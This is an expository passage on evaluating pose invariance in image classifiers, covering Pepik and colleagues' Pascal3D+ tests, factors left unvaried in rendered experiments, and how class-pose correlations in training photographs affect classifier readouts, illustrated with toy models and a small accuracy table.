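Pepik and colleagues had tested object detectors on photographs with recorded poses more than ten years earlier. The detectors were built on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG16, and the photographs came from Pascal3D+, in which annotators had matched 3D models to objects in 11 categories. They grouped the objects by one factor at a time, such as viewing direction or size, and scored the detectors separately on each group.

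No detector was equally accurate across the groups for any factor. All three were less accurate on objects that were partly hidden, cut off by the edge of the picture or less than 120 pixels tall, and on views from directly above or below. Pepik and colleagues concluded that the networks were not invariant to many aspects of appearance. They also noted that objects in the difficult groups often covered fewer pixels or were rare in training, so the drops in accuracy do not measure the effect of viewpoint alone.

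They then tried to fix the weaknesses with more varied training images. Training AlexNet on equal numbers of objects of each size improved detection of small objects by only a couple of points, and adding cut-off objects helped only when little of the object was missing. They argued that overcoming these weaknesses would require new architectures. Later results for pose are more favourable to larger training sets. In Abbas and Deny's tests, larger sets reduced the loss of accuracy at unusual orientations but did not eliminate it.

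Pepik and colleagues also grouped photographs by the similarity of their activations at each layer of AlexNet. At deeper layers, photographs in the same group more often shared a category, but the groups stayed about equally mixed in viewing direction, which the researchers interpreted as partial invariance. However, grouping can miss pose information if pose causes much less variation than class, as in the toy code (c, 0.3p), so the later probes on photographs are better evidence of what the layers encode.

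### Factors and ranges that nobody varied

Even an experiment with a perfect renderer can test only the factors that the experimenter varies. Suppose a layer has one unit that outputs the class c (1 for planes, −1 for cars) and another that outputs the pose p in bright light but c × p in dim light. If all the renders are bright, the layer passes every test of disentanglement. In dim light, turning a car changes the second unit's output in the opposite direction from turning a plane the same way, so a pose probe fitted in bright light is wrong about every car.

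A good result for one factor doesn't imply a good result for another. *PUG* measured whether the same change moves the representations of different animals in parallel directions, using a score where 1 means exactly parallel. Averaged over nine models trained on images and text, the score was 0.78 for a change of background, 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size.

Results also depend on which objects are shown. When Aubry and Russell showed AlexNet a coloured square on a coloured background, the background colour explained 40% of the variance in FC7 and the square's colour 19%. With rendered 3D models, the object's colour explained 24% and the background's 14%, measured in separate experiments. Ding's shared plane for viewing direction disappeared when scanned household objects replaced simple shapes.

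The range of poses tested affects how well a result applies to photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues as an attack in which an adversary may choose any pose. This is a good way to find failures, but the resulting error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate on ordinary photographs, in which many of those poses are rare. A test limited to ordinary poses can't show how the classifier handles unusual ones, such as an overturned bus.

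### Correlations in the photographs used for training

A probe can't infer pose from class in balanced renders, but the classifier learned from photographs, where pose and class are often correlated. Oscilloscopes, for instance, are mostly photographed from the front, and Ma and colleagues excluded such categories because their pose would be too easy to predict. A network can encode class and pose separately and still use pose as evidence for the class.

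Suppose one unit in a layer outputs the class, c, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and another unit outputs the pose, p. In the training photographs, cars and planes are equally common, but 80% of cars face left and 80% of planes face right. The most accurate class readout then needs less evidence from the first unit to choose "plane" when the object faces right.

| Test images | Readout that ignores pose | Readout that uses pose |
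|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the training correlation | 84% | 89% |
| Usual poses only | 84% | 95% |
| Unusual poses only | 84% | 62% |
| Balanced renders | 84% | 79% |

Training on photographs favours the second readout, even though it is less accurate on balanced renders. Both readouts use the same layer, in which the class and pose directions are at right angles, class and pose do not interact, and a pose probe fitted on cars works on planes. Tests of the layer alone therefore cannot show that the classifier relies on the correlation between class and pose.

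The experimenter can test whether the classifier relies on a correlation between class and pose by counting how often each class appears in each pose in the training photographs, then checking the classifier's errors on renders that show each class equally often in each pose. If it relies on the correlation, it will more often mistake left-facing planes for classes that usually face left in the photographs. Changing the pose encoded in the network, while keeping the encoded class fixed, should shift the errors in the same way.
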